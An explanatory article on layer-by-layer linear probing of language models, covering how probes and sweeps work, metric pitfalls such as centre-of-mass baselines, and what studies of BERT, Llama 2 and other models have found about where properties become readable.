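# Layer-by-layer probing of language models: why early layers score poorly, where meaning becomes readable, and which layers to choose

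## How a layer-by-layer probe works

Layer-by-layer probing measures how well a property of a text can be predicted from each layer of a language model. The model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of the text. A researcher picks a property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or expresses a stereotype, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it from one layer's activations. Repeating this at every layer gives a layer sweep, a curve of the probe's score against depth.

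Probes for complex properties usually score poorly in the early layers and best somewhere in the middle or later. The common explanation, often at least partly right, is that the early layers have not yet built the features in question. A low early score can also come from the researcher's choice of token to probe or from the limits of a linear classifier. A high score can come from a word in the test sentences that gives away the answer, and it does not establish that the model uses the information. Interpreting the scores therefore requires knowing what a layer holds and what a probe measures.

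### What a layer holds

Before any layer runs, the model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table that holds one fixed vector per token, called an embedding. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what follows as a running sum. Each token position has its own vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. Every layer adds something to it, in two steps. If $x_i^{(\ell)}$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

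$$u_i = x_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell\big(x_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,x_i^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(\ell)} = u_i + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(u_i).$$

Only the attention step moves information between positions. An attention head computes a set of weights for position $i$, one for each position up to and including $i$. It multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a matrix, takes the weighted sum, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at $i$. A layer runs many such heads in parallel, and their outputs add up. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then works on each position separately, and can combine the information attention has brought there in non-linear ways.

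At layer 0, the embedding, no attention has happened yet. **Each position holds information only about its own token**, plus the position number in models such as GPT-2 that add a position vector to the embedding. In "The nurse said that she was tired", the layer-0 vector for "she" is the same as in every other sentence, and it can carry information about the nurse only after a layer of attention. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a model with no layers, which can at best predict the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". If a researcher probes the full stop at the end of each sentence, every sentence gives the same layer-0 vector (apart from position), so the probe has no information about the sentence's other tokens, whatever property it is meant to detect.

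What one layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a property that becomes readable at layer 5 may still be readable at layer 20 without any further work on it. The stream also has no preferred axes, because rotating it together with every matrix that acts on it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no particular reason to expect a property to sit in a single coordinate, and a sensible probe weighs all of them.

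Hugging Face's Transformers, the library that most of this research uses, returns one set of vectors for the embedding and one for the output of each layer, according to the *Transformers documentation*. A model with $L$ layers can therefore be probed at $L+1$ places. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul and colleagues (2026) probed all 49 places in Gemma-4-12B, an open Google model with 48 layers. They fed it speech instead of text, but their unusually careful protocol applies directly to text.

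### The linear probe

Let $h$ be the activation vector for one text at one layer, and let the label $y$ be 1 if the text has the property and 0 if not. The standard linear probe is a logistic regression:

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The weights $w$, one per coordinate, define a direction in activation space. The probe measures how far $h$ lies along that direction, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, find $w$ and $b$ by minimising

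$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_2^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe gives to label 1 for text $i$. The sum grows when the probe is confidently wrong. The last term, the L2 penalty, keeps the weights small, and with language models it is hard to do without. A vector may have 4,000 coordinates and the dataset only a few hundred texts, and with more coordinates than texts a linear classifier can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even random ones. Wang and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ on data kept apart for the purpose. Many papers report a constant $C$ instead, after the convention of the scikit-learn library. It runs the other way: a small $C$ means a heavy penalty.

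For more than two classes, the probe has one row of weights per class and a softmax in place of $\sigma$. For a numerical property, such as how concrete people judge a word to be, researchers use ridge regression, which is linear regression with the same penalty. They report $R^2$, the share of the variation that the probe predicts. In every version, training changes only the probe and leaves the language model frozen.

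Accuracy is the share of held-out texts that the probe labels correctly. It means little without the chance level, which is 50% for two equally common classes. In *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how models retrieve items from a list, guessing would give 5% accuracy for a probe with 20 classes and about 1.2% for one with 82. The baseline is higher when the classes are unequal. If 90 texts in 100 lack the property, a probe that always outputs "no" is 90% accurate.

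Macro-F1 corrects for this. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts assigned to a class that belong there) and recall (the share of texts in the class that the probe found). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, with every class weighted equally. The probe that always answers "no" gets 0.95 for the common class and 0 for the rare one, so its macro-F1 is 0.47. Rahul and colleagues report the same baseline for detecting the start of a word, where their best probe scores 0.76.

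AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is computed from every possible pair of one text with the property and one without. It is the share of pairs in which the text with the property gets the higher probe score, with ties counting half. Wang and colleagues chose AUC because chance level is 0.5 whatever the mix of classes and there is no threshold to set.

The idea of putting such a probe at every layer comes from image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared their probes to thermometers that measure a network at many points without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 94% after the first block they measured and 31% after the last, rarely rising between blocks. They also built an excessively deep network of 128 layers,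 with a shortcut around the first half. Using probes, they found that training had left the first half useless, which the overall loss did not show.

Language researchers were starting to probe recurrent networks at about the same time. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount that critics soon faulted this work, mainly for missing baselines: in badly designed experiments, random embeddings seemed to hold more information than trained ones.

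The steady rise in probe scores that Alain and Bengio found in image networks does not carry over to language models. Their probes predicted the same categories that the network was training to predict, and the training loss pushes the last layer to make those categories linearly separable, so a steady rise towards the output is roughly what one would hope for. A language model trains to predict the next token, and the researcher chooses the probed property afterwards, so the scores need not keep rising. In Gemma-4-12B, the macro-F1 for identifying which of 57 speech sounds is being spoken is 0.04 at layer 0, 0.65 at layer 11 and 0.08 at layer 48.

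### Running a sweep

A sweep starts with labelled texts. Some researchers write minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ as little as possible apart from the label. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, paired "She betrayed the woman" with "She greeted the woman" to probe for moral content. Others generate the labels by rule. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 ordinary sentences and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. In a sample checked by a language model, about 6% of the damaged sentences were still grammatical, so even a perfect detector of grammaticality would disagree with some of the labels. Anything else in the input also affects the activations, so Rahul and colleagues left out even a simple instruction to listen, which attention would have mixed into every later position.

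Next the researcher divides the texts into a training set and a test set, the step where sweeps most easily go wrong. A random split is seldom good enough. Suppose a dataset contains the same question twice, once with a short-term answer and once with a long-term one. If one copy lands in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe can draw on their shared wording, and its score no longer shows how well it handles new texts. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of this kind and kept both members of each pair in the same set. Rahul and colleagues kept each speaker in one set, except when the task was to identify the speaker, which makes that impossible.

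Templates need similar care. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, probed for relations such as synonymy, using 1,000 word pairs per relation. They first split the pairs so that no word appeared in both the training and test sets, then put each pair into three carrier sentences such as "Consider A and B together". If they had built the sentences before splitting, the same pair could have appeared in one sentence in training and another in the test. Every relation appears in all three carrier sentences, so the choice of sentence gives no clue to the label. But the training and test sentences share the same three frames, so a good score is no evidence that the probe would work on freely written text.

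The researcher then runs every text through the model once and saves the activations at all layers. Training the probes takes many passes over the data, and reading saved activations is much faster than rerunning the model on each pass. Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, but 6,000 a second from stored features. The saved activations can take up a lot of disk space, however. The speech recordings in the Gemma study come to 357,008 tokens, and storing 3,840 two-byte numbers per token at each of 49 places in the model would take about 134 gigabytes.

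A probe takes one vector as input, but most texts have many tokens, so the researcher has to pick one token's vector or pool the vectors of several. Wang and colleagues use the last token of the sentence, Diera and Scherp average over all tokens, and *Shifting Mechanisms* uses the token that names the item in question. The choice affects the score and can determine it at early layers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues first used the last token of their formatted prompts, which was always the same line break. Switching to the last token of the actual answer raised their best accuracy from about 93% to 99.2%.

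Before fitting, it is good practice to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training set alone so that the probe uses no information from the test set. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that most earlier work skipped this step, and that standardising cannot change whether two classes are linearly separable. But if the fit penalises the weights, standardising does change the solution. Rios-Sialer and colleagues explain that the penalty treats all weights alike, so without scaling, the coordinates that vary most have an advantage.

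Using raw activations and one fixed penalty for every layer also biases the comparison against early layers, regardless of what they encode. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, Reblitz-Richardson found that activations grow about eightfold in size from the early layers to the late ones. A probe needs larger weights to produce the same output from smaller activations, and the penalty increases with the size of the weights.

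The next step is to fit one probe per layer, with everything except the layer held constant. Rahul and colleagues drew their samples and five training/test splits once, before probing any layer, and gave the probes at all 49 places identical starting weights. A difference in score between two layers then reflects their activations rather than random variation in the samples, splits or starting weights. At every layer, they also trained a second probe on shuffled labels to get a baseline score for when there is no real pattern to learn. Repetition helps estimate the noise, so *Shifting Mechanisms* redrew both training and test prompts eight times and reports the spread. The last step is to plot the held-out score and the baseline against depth. For comparisons between models, the horizontal axis is usually relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers.

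### Onset, peak and centre of mass

Researchers like to boil the curve down to a number or two. The onset is the first layer at which the probe clearly beats its baseline, and the peak is the layer with the highest score. The centre of mass is the average layer number, weighted by score:

$$\mathrm{CoM} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell \, a_\ell}{\sum_\ell a_\ell},$$

where $a_\ell$ is the score at layer $\ell$. Dividing by the highest layer number puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

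Take a made-up model with four layers plus the embedding, and a yes-or-no property with chance at 0.50.

| Layer | Score | Layer × score | Score minus chance | Layer × (score minus chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 2.70 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 3.40 | 0.35 | 1.40 |
| Sum | 3.60 | 8.25 | 1.10 | 3.25 |

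The peak is layer 3, a relative depth of 0.75. The onset depends on what counts as clearly above chance. Reblitz-Richardson uses the first layer that scores 0.6 or above, which here is layer 2. With 1,000 test sentences, the onset could arguably be layer 1, because its score of 0.55 would be about three standard errors above chance. With 100 sentences, the same score would be only one standard error above chance, which could easily be luck. A fixed threshold can also be too low. One of Reblitz-Richardson's test sets has 40 pairs, or 80 sentences, so 0.6 is less than two standard errors above chance, and any of the model's 16 layers could reach it by luck.

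The centre of mass of the raw scores is 8.25 / 3.60 = 2.29, or 0.57 after dividing by 4. Subtracting chance from each score first gives 3.25 / 1.10 = 2.95, or 0.74. This moves the concept's measured position from just past the middle of the model to about three quarters of the way up, although the model, probes and curve are the same. The raw version is lower because it gives layer 0 a weight of 0.50 for scoring at chance, which pulls the average towards the middle.

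This problem affects published results too. Diera and Scherp use the raw version of the formula and find centres of mass near 0.5 for every relation in all three of their models, which range from 6 to 32 layers. Any flat curve has its centre at 0.5, whatever its height, and the peaks in their data are only a few percentage points above the average over layers. The formula would therefore have given a value near 0.5 almost regardless of which layers scored slightly higher. Their peak layers are no stronger evidence, because the confidence intervals are wide and the relations don't peak in a consistent order.

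*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026), which probed ten models for 58 properties of words, subtracts the lowest layer's score from every layer before taking the average. In the table above, this has the same effect as subtracting chance. When a curve is nearly flat, however, this method errs in the opposite direction. If five layers score 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, subtracting the lowest leaves 0.01 at the last layer and zero at the others, so the centre of mass moves to 1.0. Subtracting chance would leave it at 0.50. Reporting the full curve avoids both errors. If there is room for only one number, it should come with its formula.

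### Present, readable, used

A sweep measures where a linear probe can read a property, but this alone doesn't establish where the information is present or where the model uses it.

Processing cannot create information about the input. If $Z$ is computed from $Y$ and $Y$ from $X$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, which means that $Z$ has no more information about $X$ than $Y$ has. Taken over all positions together, a later layer therefore holds no more information about the text than the ordered embeddings do. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, printed once as a picture and once as the file's raw hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but people can recognize the lion only in the picture. A single position can gain information, because attention brings it in from other positions. A low score at layer 0 on one chosen token can therefore mean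 that the token lacks the information, while a low score on the whole text can only mean that the information is not yet in a form the probe can read.

Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, probed Gemma 3 1B for whether phrases like "not wonderful" are positive or negative overall. The probe scored exactly 50% at layer 0 and 100% by layer 8, although both words were present from the start.

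A more powerful probe could combine the two words itself, but a flexible enough classifier can reconstruct properties that the layer does not explicitly represent. The curve then flattens and measures the classifier rather than the layer. Using only linear probes has a drawback too, because it relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), finds much better support for the weak form of this hypothesis, that some concepts are encoded this way, than for the strong form, that all are. The exceptions it lists include the state of the board in a model that plays a game. A linear probe could miss a concept of that kind even at a layer where the model has fully computed it.

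Probe scores don't show whether a model uses the information a probe can read, and Rahul and colleagues call their curves a descriptive map that leaves this question open. Answering it requires changing the model's activations and observing the effect. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 36 layers, to study its preference between short-term and long-term options. Their probe read the preference best at layer 26. They then added the direction this probe had found to the residual stream, one layer at a time, to push the model towards long-term answers. On their scale, the unmodified model scores 0.17. A push at layer 26 raised the score to 0.40, while the same push at layer 19 raised it to 0.72, and the effective range was layers 19 to 22. Part of that gap may arise because a push at layer 19 has more layers left to act through. A push of fixed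 size would also be relatively weaker at layer 26 if activations in this model grow with depth, as they do in OLMo-2.

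## What layer sweeps have found, from word identity to complex concepts

Much of what researchers believe about the order in which language models process text comes from studies of BERT, which Google released in 2018. Google trained it to fill in hidden words rather than to predict the next one, and its attention uses the words on both sides of a position. The base version has 12 layers.

The idea that depth tracks linguistic complexity is slightly older. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, recount two results from 2018 on recurrent networks, the kind of model that came before transformers. In a model called ELMo, Peters and colleagues predicted parts of speech better from the first hidden layer and word senses better from the second. Blevins and colleagues found a finer gradation. A word's part of speech was readable lowest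 down, followed by its parent in the sentence's grammatical tree, then its grandparent, then its great-grandparent. (In "She ate a green apple", the parent of "green" is "apple", and its grandparent is "ate".)

### The pipeline claim

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) found that the regions of BERT responsible for several language tasks appear in the same order, from lower layers to higher ones, as the steps in older language software. Researchers still debate this claim. Before neural networks took over, language software typically ran as a chain of separate programs, each working on the output of the one before. One program labelled each word with its type, such as noun or verb (part-of-speech tagging), and the next worked out the grammatical structure (parsing). Others picked out the names of people and places (named-entity recognition), determined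 who did what to whom (semantic role labelling) and decided which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference).

Tenney and colleagues located each task in two ways. For the centre of gravity, a single probe receives a weighted mix of all the layers and learns the weights together with the task. For task $\tau$,

$$s_\tau = \mathrm{softmax}(a_\tau), \qquad h_\tau = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell)}, \qquad \text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\tau^{(\ell)}.$$

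The probe learns one number per layer, $a_\tau^{(\ell)}$, and an overall scale, $\gamma_\tau$. The softmax turns the numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. If a probe weighted the embedding and all 12 layers of BERT-base equally, its centre of gravity would be layer 6, so a value near the middle may only mean that the weights are nearly equal. Neighbouring layers also hold similar vectors, so a probe can shift weight between them with little effect on its performance.

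The expected layer avoids some of this by looking at gains. It needs a whole series of probes, where probe $P_\tau^{(\ell)}$ has access to layers 0 to $\ell$. The gain from layer $\ell$ is how much the score improves when the probe gets that layer too:

$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}\big(P_\tau^{(\ell)}\big) - \mathrm{Score}\big(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad \text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}.$$

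The made-up four-layer model from earlier scored 0.50, 0.55, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.85 at layers 0 to 4. If the cumulative probes score the same, except that the last one stays at 0.90 because it can still use layer 3, the gains are 0.05, 0.25, 0.10 and 0. The expected layer is then (1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.10) / 0.40, or about 2.1. The original scores peak at layer 3, and their centre of mass after subtracting chance was 2.95.

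The expected layer excludes anything a probe can already read at layer 0. If a task's score rises from 90% at the embedding to 96% with all layers, the expected layer describes only the last six points. A task can therefore have a late expected layer and still score very well in early layers, so the order that Tenney and colleagues found does not alone show which tasks score poorly there. The order is also an average over many sentences, and Tenney and colleagues note that BERT often adjusts it on individual examples.

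### Where the gains are

Kunz and Kuhlmann object to the usual practice of placing a property at the layer where its probe scores highest. In a pipeline built by hand, one would place the part-of-speech tagger at the step that adds the tags, no matter how long later steps carry them along. So they measured what each layer adds to the one before it:

$$G_i = \mathrm{Acc}\big([h^{(i)}; h^{(i-1)}]\big) - \mathrm{Acc}\big(h^{(i-1)}\big).$$

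The square brackets mean that the probe gets both vectors, joined end to end. It needs both since a layer may lose some old information while adding new, and a plain difference between two accuracies would hide that. To compare tasks, the researchers set negative gains to zero and divided each layer's gain by the sum over all layers.

They trained on 1,000 sentences per language, using seven 12-layer BERT models, for Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. Their probe was a small neural network with 64 hidden units, not a linear classifier. The tasks came in pairs, with one member that should need deeper processing. One pair was about parts of speech. Some words had the tag they carry most often, and others had an unusual one, as a word like "run" does when it is mostly a verb but appears as a noun in "a long run". The other pair asked for the position of a word's grammatical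 parent or grandparent. The results, averaged over the seven models, were:

| Task | Layer with the highest accuracy | Layer with the largest gain | Share of all gains in layers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual part of speech | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Unusual part of speech | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

Accuracy peaks in the expected order within each pair. However, the first three layers account for 61% to 77% of the total gain, compared with the 25% expected if all 12 layers contributed equally. The largest gain also comes earlier for the unusual tags than for the usual ones, although the unusual tags should need more context. In English BERT, accuracy on unusual tags is highest at layer 7, but the largest single gain is at layer 1.

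A word's vector can first include information about its neighbours at layer 1, and one neighbour is often enough to identify the word's part of speech. An article before "run", for example, makes it a noun. For this reason, Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that these tasks rely mostly on rather shallow features.

The two pictures conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a task makes 75% of its gains evenly over layers 1 to 3, and the other 25% evenly over layers 4 to 12. Its expected layer is 3.5, because the small late gains pull the average up. Accuracy could peak later still, at whichever layer brings the last small gain. A statement like "BERT does parsing in layer 6" leaves out this spread across layers. The peak is the right number for finding where a probe works best, but it can come several layers after the model first computes the information.

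Results also vary a lot between models. Accuracy on unusual tags peaks at layer 4 in the Finnish model and layer 11 in the German one. Layer 1 contributes 46% of the gains on those tags in English but only 3% in Turkish, where the big jump comes at layer 2. Kunz and Kuhlmann don't attribute this to the languages, since the models also differ in training data and some other training details. A difference of half a layer between two tasks, like the one between parents and grandparents, means little when accuracy on the same task can peak seven layers apart in two BERT models.

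Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, studied BERT with GridLoc, a probe that takes account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds as well as layers. They found other regularities that were stronger than the ordering by layer, and concluded that "pseudo-cognitive appeals to layer depth" may not be the best way to explain how BERT works.

On average, probes for tasks that need more context tend to do best in somewhat higher layers, but the stages overlap heavily and their exact order depends on the measure and the model. The evidence is also narrow. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, with 1,015 results for individual models, and found that the field has concentrated on English, on BERT, and on easily studied phenomena such as parts of speech and agreement. Models did well on those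 phenomena. Results were weaker and more variable where syntax meets meaning, for example in working out who "herself" refers to, or in linking "what" to the object of "buy" in "What did she buy?". The benchmark paper *Holmes* found that, in the existing literature, only three models had each been probed on more than a fifth of the tasks it covers.

### Word identity and inflection in newer models

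*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2026) probed 25 models, from BERT Base to the more recent Qwen2.5-7B, across six languages. It tested whether each word's lemma and inflection could be read from the models' layers. The lemma is the dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and the inflection is a grammatical form such as past tense or plural.

Lemma and inflection don't follow the usual curve. A linear probe recovers the lemma with an accuracy of roughly 0.8 to 1.0 in the earliest layers, and does worse with depth. Its accuracy for inflection stays at about 0.9 to 1.0 in every layer. The high early accuracy makes sense because the token alone determines the embedding, so the word's identity is easy to read there. The exact identity of the current word becomes less useful as the model works toward predicting the next one, and Li and Subramani suggest that the model replaces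 this information with more compact, predictive representations. Tense and number stay useful for longer, presumably because the words that follow often have to agree with them.

The falling curve for lemmas shows only that a *linear* probe does worse. Word identity is encoded increasingly non-linearly in the deeper layers, and a more flexible classifier can recover some of what the linear one misses. In control tasks, the lemma probes also learned random labels well, so much of their success comes from memorising which vector goes with which word. The inflection probes did much better on the real labels than on random ones, which means they had learned a pattern that holds across words.

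An earlier version of the paper, titled *Echoes of BERT*, reported that newer models such as Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 follow the same order as BERT, with syntax in the early layers, entities and semantic roles in the middle, and coreference and relations later. The version published in July 2026 focuses on lemmas and inflection, and its abstract no longer includes that claim. Such an order seems plausible in newer models, but the problems that Kunz and Kuhlmann found in BERT would apply to it too, so it is best treated as a rough guide.

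### Sentiment, facts and reasoning

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on nine models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Qwen families, using nine datasets with yes-or-no labels. They argue that simple concepts become readable in shallow layers and complex ones only in deeper layers.

Three of the datasets test facts. Cities has statements such as one placing Zagreb in Japan, Counterfact covers a wider range of facts, and CommonClaim has statements that people judged by whether they are commonly known to be true. Four involve emotion or tone. STSA and IMDb contain film reviews, Sarcasm has news headlines, and HateEval has tweets, some of them hateful. The remaining two need some reasoning. StrategyQA has questions such as whether a llama could give birth twice during a war from 1945 to 1946, and Coinflip lists people who do or don't flip a coin and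 asks whether it is still heads up.

These are the accuracies in Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers:

| Dataset | First layer | 25% depth | 50% depth | 67% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.481 | 0.985 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Counterfact | 0.486 | 0.763 | 0.812 | 0.776 | 0.760 |
| CommonClaim | 0.741 | 0.733 | 0.758 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| STSA | 0.697 | 0.930 | 0.939 | 0.938 | 0.935 |
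| IMDb | 0.732 | 0.942 | 0.945 | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| Sarcasm | 0.692 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.924 | 0.910 |
| HateEval | 0.719 | 0.832 | 0.839 | 0.838 | 0.835 |
| StrategyQA | 0.567 | 0.676 | 0.763 | 0.716 | 0.693 |
| Coinflip | 0.475 | 0.530 | 0.825 | 0.795 | 0.645 |

Probe scores rise clearly from the first layer on every dataset except CommonClaim, and on most datasets they are flat or falling after the halfway point. They fall most on reasoning tasks. On Coinflip, the score drops 18 points between the middle of the model and the end, whereas sentiment stays readable to the last layer.

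In the first column, the probes are at chance for Cities, Counterfact and Coinflip and not far above it for StrategyQA, but they are already right about 70% of the time for reviews, headlines and tweets. In all nine models, first-layer accuracy is between 0.67 and 0.79 on the emotion datasets and never exceeds 0.52 on Counterfact. A film review often contains a word like "worst" that reveals its sentiment, and one round of attention is enough to pick it up. But no single word shows that "The city of Zagreb is in Japan" is false, so the model has to combine the city and the country and compare them with what it learned in training.

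Several models score below chance on the Cities dataset in the first layer, with accuracies as low as 0.44. Randomly splitting the statements into training and test sets could cause this. If the true statement about Zagreb is in the training set and a false one is in the test set, a probe that has learned to associate "Zagreb" with "true" will get the test statement wrong.

On CommonClaim, the models build up something relevant to common knowledge over the first half of their layers. Jin and colleagues instead group it with HateEval as a task already solved in the shallower layers. But accuracy alone is misleading in Llama 2 7B, where the first-layer probe has an accuracy of 0.74 and an F1 of 0.03. The low F1 means that the probe almost never gives the rarer answer, and always giving the common answer would be about as accurate. AUC, which doesn't depend on the mix of classes, rises from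 0.62 in the first layer to 0.74 halfway up. In Gemma 2B, where accuracy and F1 are close to each other, accuracy rises from 0.58 to 0.67.

On STSA, the accuracy of sentiment probes on Llama 2 7B starts at 0.68, drops to 0.51 at a quarter of the depth and recovers to 0.85 at half, while AUC rises from 0.74 to 0.91 to 0.95 over the same three points. The dip in accuracy is an accident of how the probe was fitted. At a quarter of the depth, the probe ranks reviews very well, but its threshold is in the wrong place, so it classifies nearly all of them as positive.

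The broader claim, that complex concepts need deeper layers, is partly circular. Jin and colleagues count a dataset as easy if the probes reach high accuracy at an early or middle depth, and as complex if they reach it only in deeper layers or not at all, so complex tasks are deeper by definition. They also report how often Llama 3 8B Instruct answers correctly when asked directly, a more independent measure of difficulty that matches depth only loosely. The model gets 66% on Sarcasm and 70% on StrategyQA, so Sarcasm should be the harder of the two. In Llama 2 13B, however, the Sarcasm probe scores 0.915 a quarter of the way up, while the StrategyQA probe doesn't exceed 0.763 at any depth in the table. Cities is another mismatch, with 77% when the model answers directly and about 99% for the probe.

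Jin and colleagues also conclude that larger models represent concepts earlier. At a quarter of the depth, the Counterfact probe scores 0.684 in Llama 2 7B and 0.763 in the 13B version. Some of this difference comes from measuring depth as a fraction of the model's layers, because a quarter of the way up is layer 8 in the smaller model and layer 10 in the larger one. At the same relative depth, a model with more layers has applied more of them to the input.

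Studies disagree about the depth at which "emotion" becomes readable, partly because they use different sentences. Probes score well above chance on the film reviews after one layer, because single words can reveal whether a review is positive or negative. Leung's experiment also tested positive and negative sentiment, but its probe started at chance because it used phrases like "not wonderful", where single words don't help. Although both experiments are labeled "sentiment", neither shows the depth at which sentiment in general becomes readable.

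### Relations between several entities

The datasets above have one label per text. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, tried to read out a whole network of relations for each text. Their texts describe five kinds of structure: family trees, objects arranged in space, stops on a metro map, variables ordered by size, and people who do things to each other.

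A polar probe learns a matrix $B$ that projects the model's activations into a smaller space. For two entities $i$ and $j$, with vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$, it computes

$$\delta_{ij} = B(h_i - h_j).$$

The length of $\delta_{ij}$ should match the number of steps between the two entities in the network, so that directly related entities end up close together. Its direction should indicate the type of relation. The probe learns a reference direction $p_r$ for each type $r$, such as "mother of", and compares $\delta_{ij}$ with $p_r$ by cosine similarity, $\delta_{ij} \cdot p_r \,/\, (\lVert \delta_{ij} \rVert \lVert p_r \rVert)$. All steps before the distances and angles are computed are linear.

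The design makes it harder for a probe to score well from wording or word order alone. Each structure has many descriptions, with the statements in random order and each relation phrased in either direction ("James is the dad of Joseph" or "Joseph is the son of James"). Because related people still tend to appear near each other in these descriptions, Diego-Simón and colleagues added a final question that lists all the names in a fixed order, and probed the names there. They trained the probe on 30 structures per domain and tested it on 50 others.

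In Llama 3 8B, the scores peak around layers 12 to 15 of 32, a relative depth of 0.38 to 0.47. The scores are Spearman's $\rho$, a correlation between the predicted and true rankings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. $\rho$ reaches about 0.80 for predicting which entities are related, and between 0.50 and 0.70 for predicting how they are related. Unlike in earlier results for syntax, the scores don't fall sharply in the late layers. The same probe scores near zero at every layer of a copy of the model with random weights. This baseline is needed because even untrained attention mixes the words of a text together, and a probe with many free parameters might have scored above zero from that mixing alone.

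Two domains depart from the common curve. In family trees, the type of relation is fairly readable even in shallow layers. Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute this to the names. "Amelia" is usually a woman's name, and the embedding reflects this, so a probe can rule out "father of" and "son of" before the model has processed the description. In metro maps, the type of relation peaks later and never scores as well. Distances along metro lines don't fit neatly into flat space, so the low score may come from the geometry the probe assumes as well as from the model.

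The middle-layer result also has limited generality. Adding two more entities cuts the score for relation type by more than half in metro maps and in the social scenes, and the score also drops when the names or phrasing are new to the probe. In OLMo-7B, which has public checkpoints from its training, scores were still rising at the last of the nine checkpoints tested. So the model learns to lay out relations in this way, but does so reliably only for small structures.

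### What an early score depends on

These sweeps suggest that a concept's early-layer score depends mainly on how much a single word reveals about it, and less on how abstract it is. Whether a review is favourable is arguably more abstract than whether Zagreb is in Japan, but a first-layer probe does far better on the review. Lemmas, inflections and the likely gender of a name are available in the word's own vector, and probes read them well at the bottom of the model. Sentiment, sarcasm and hate speech are partly predictable from vocabulary, and their early scores fall in between. Truth, negation, the final state of a coin and the relations in a family tree depend on combinations of words, so early probes score at or near chance unless a name or some other cue makes the answer easier to predict.

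Accuracy can then climb at different rates on different datasets. In Llama 2 13B, Cities and Coinflip both start at chance, but a quarter of the way up, the Cities probe is almost perfect and the Coinflip probe has barely improved. Recalling which country a city is in may take only a few layers. For the coin, the model has to keep track of every flip in the list, because an even number of flips cancels out. This fits the idea that longer chains of processing need deeper layers, but with only 500 examples the Coinflip scores are noisy. In Gemma 7B, Coinflip accuracy is 0.69 in the first layer and 0.61 at a quarter of the depth, which is hard to explain by any gradual computation.

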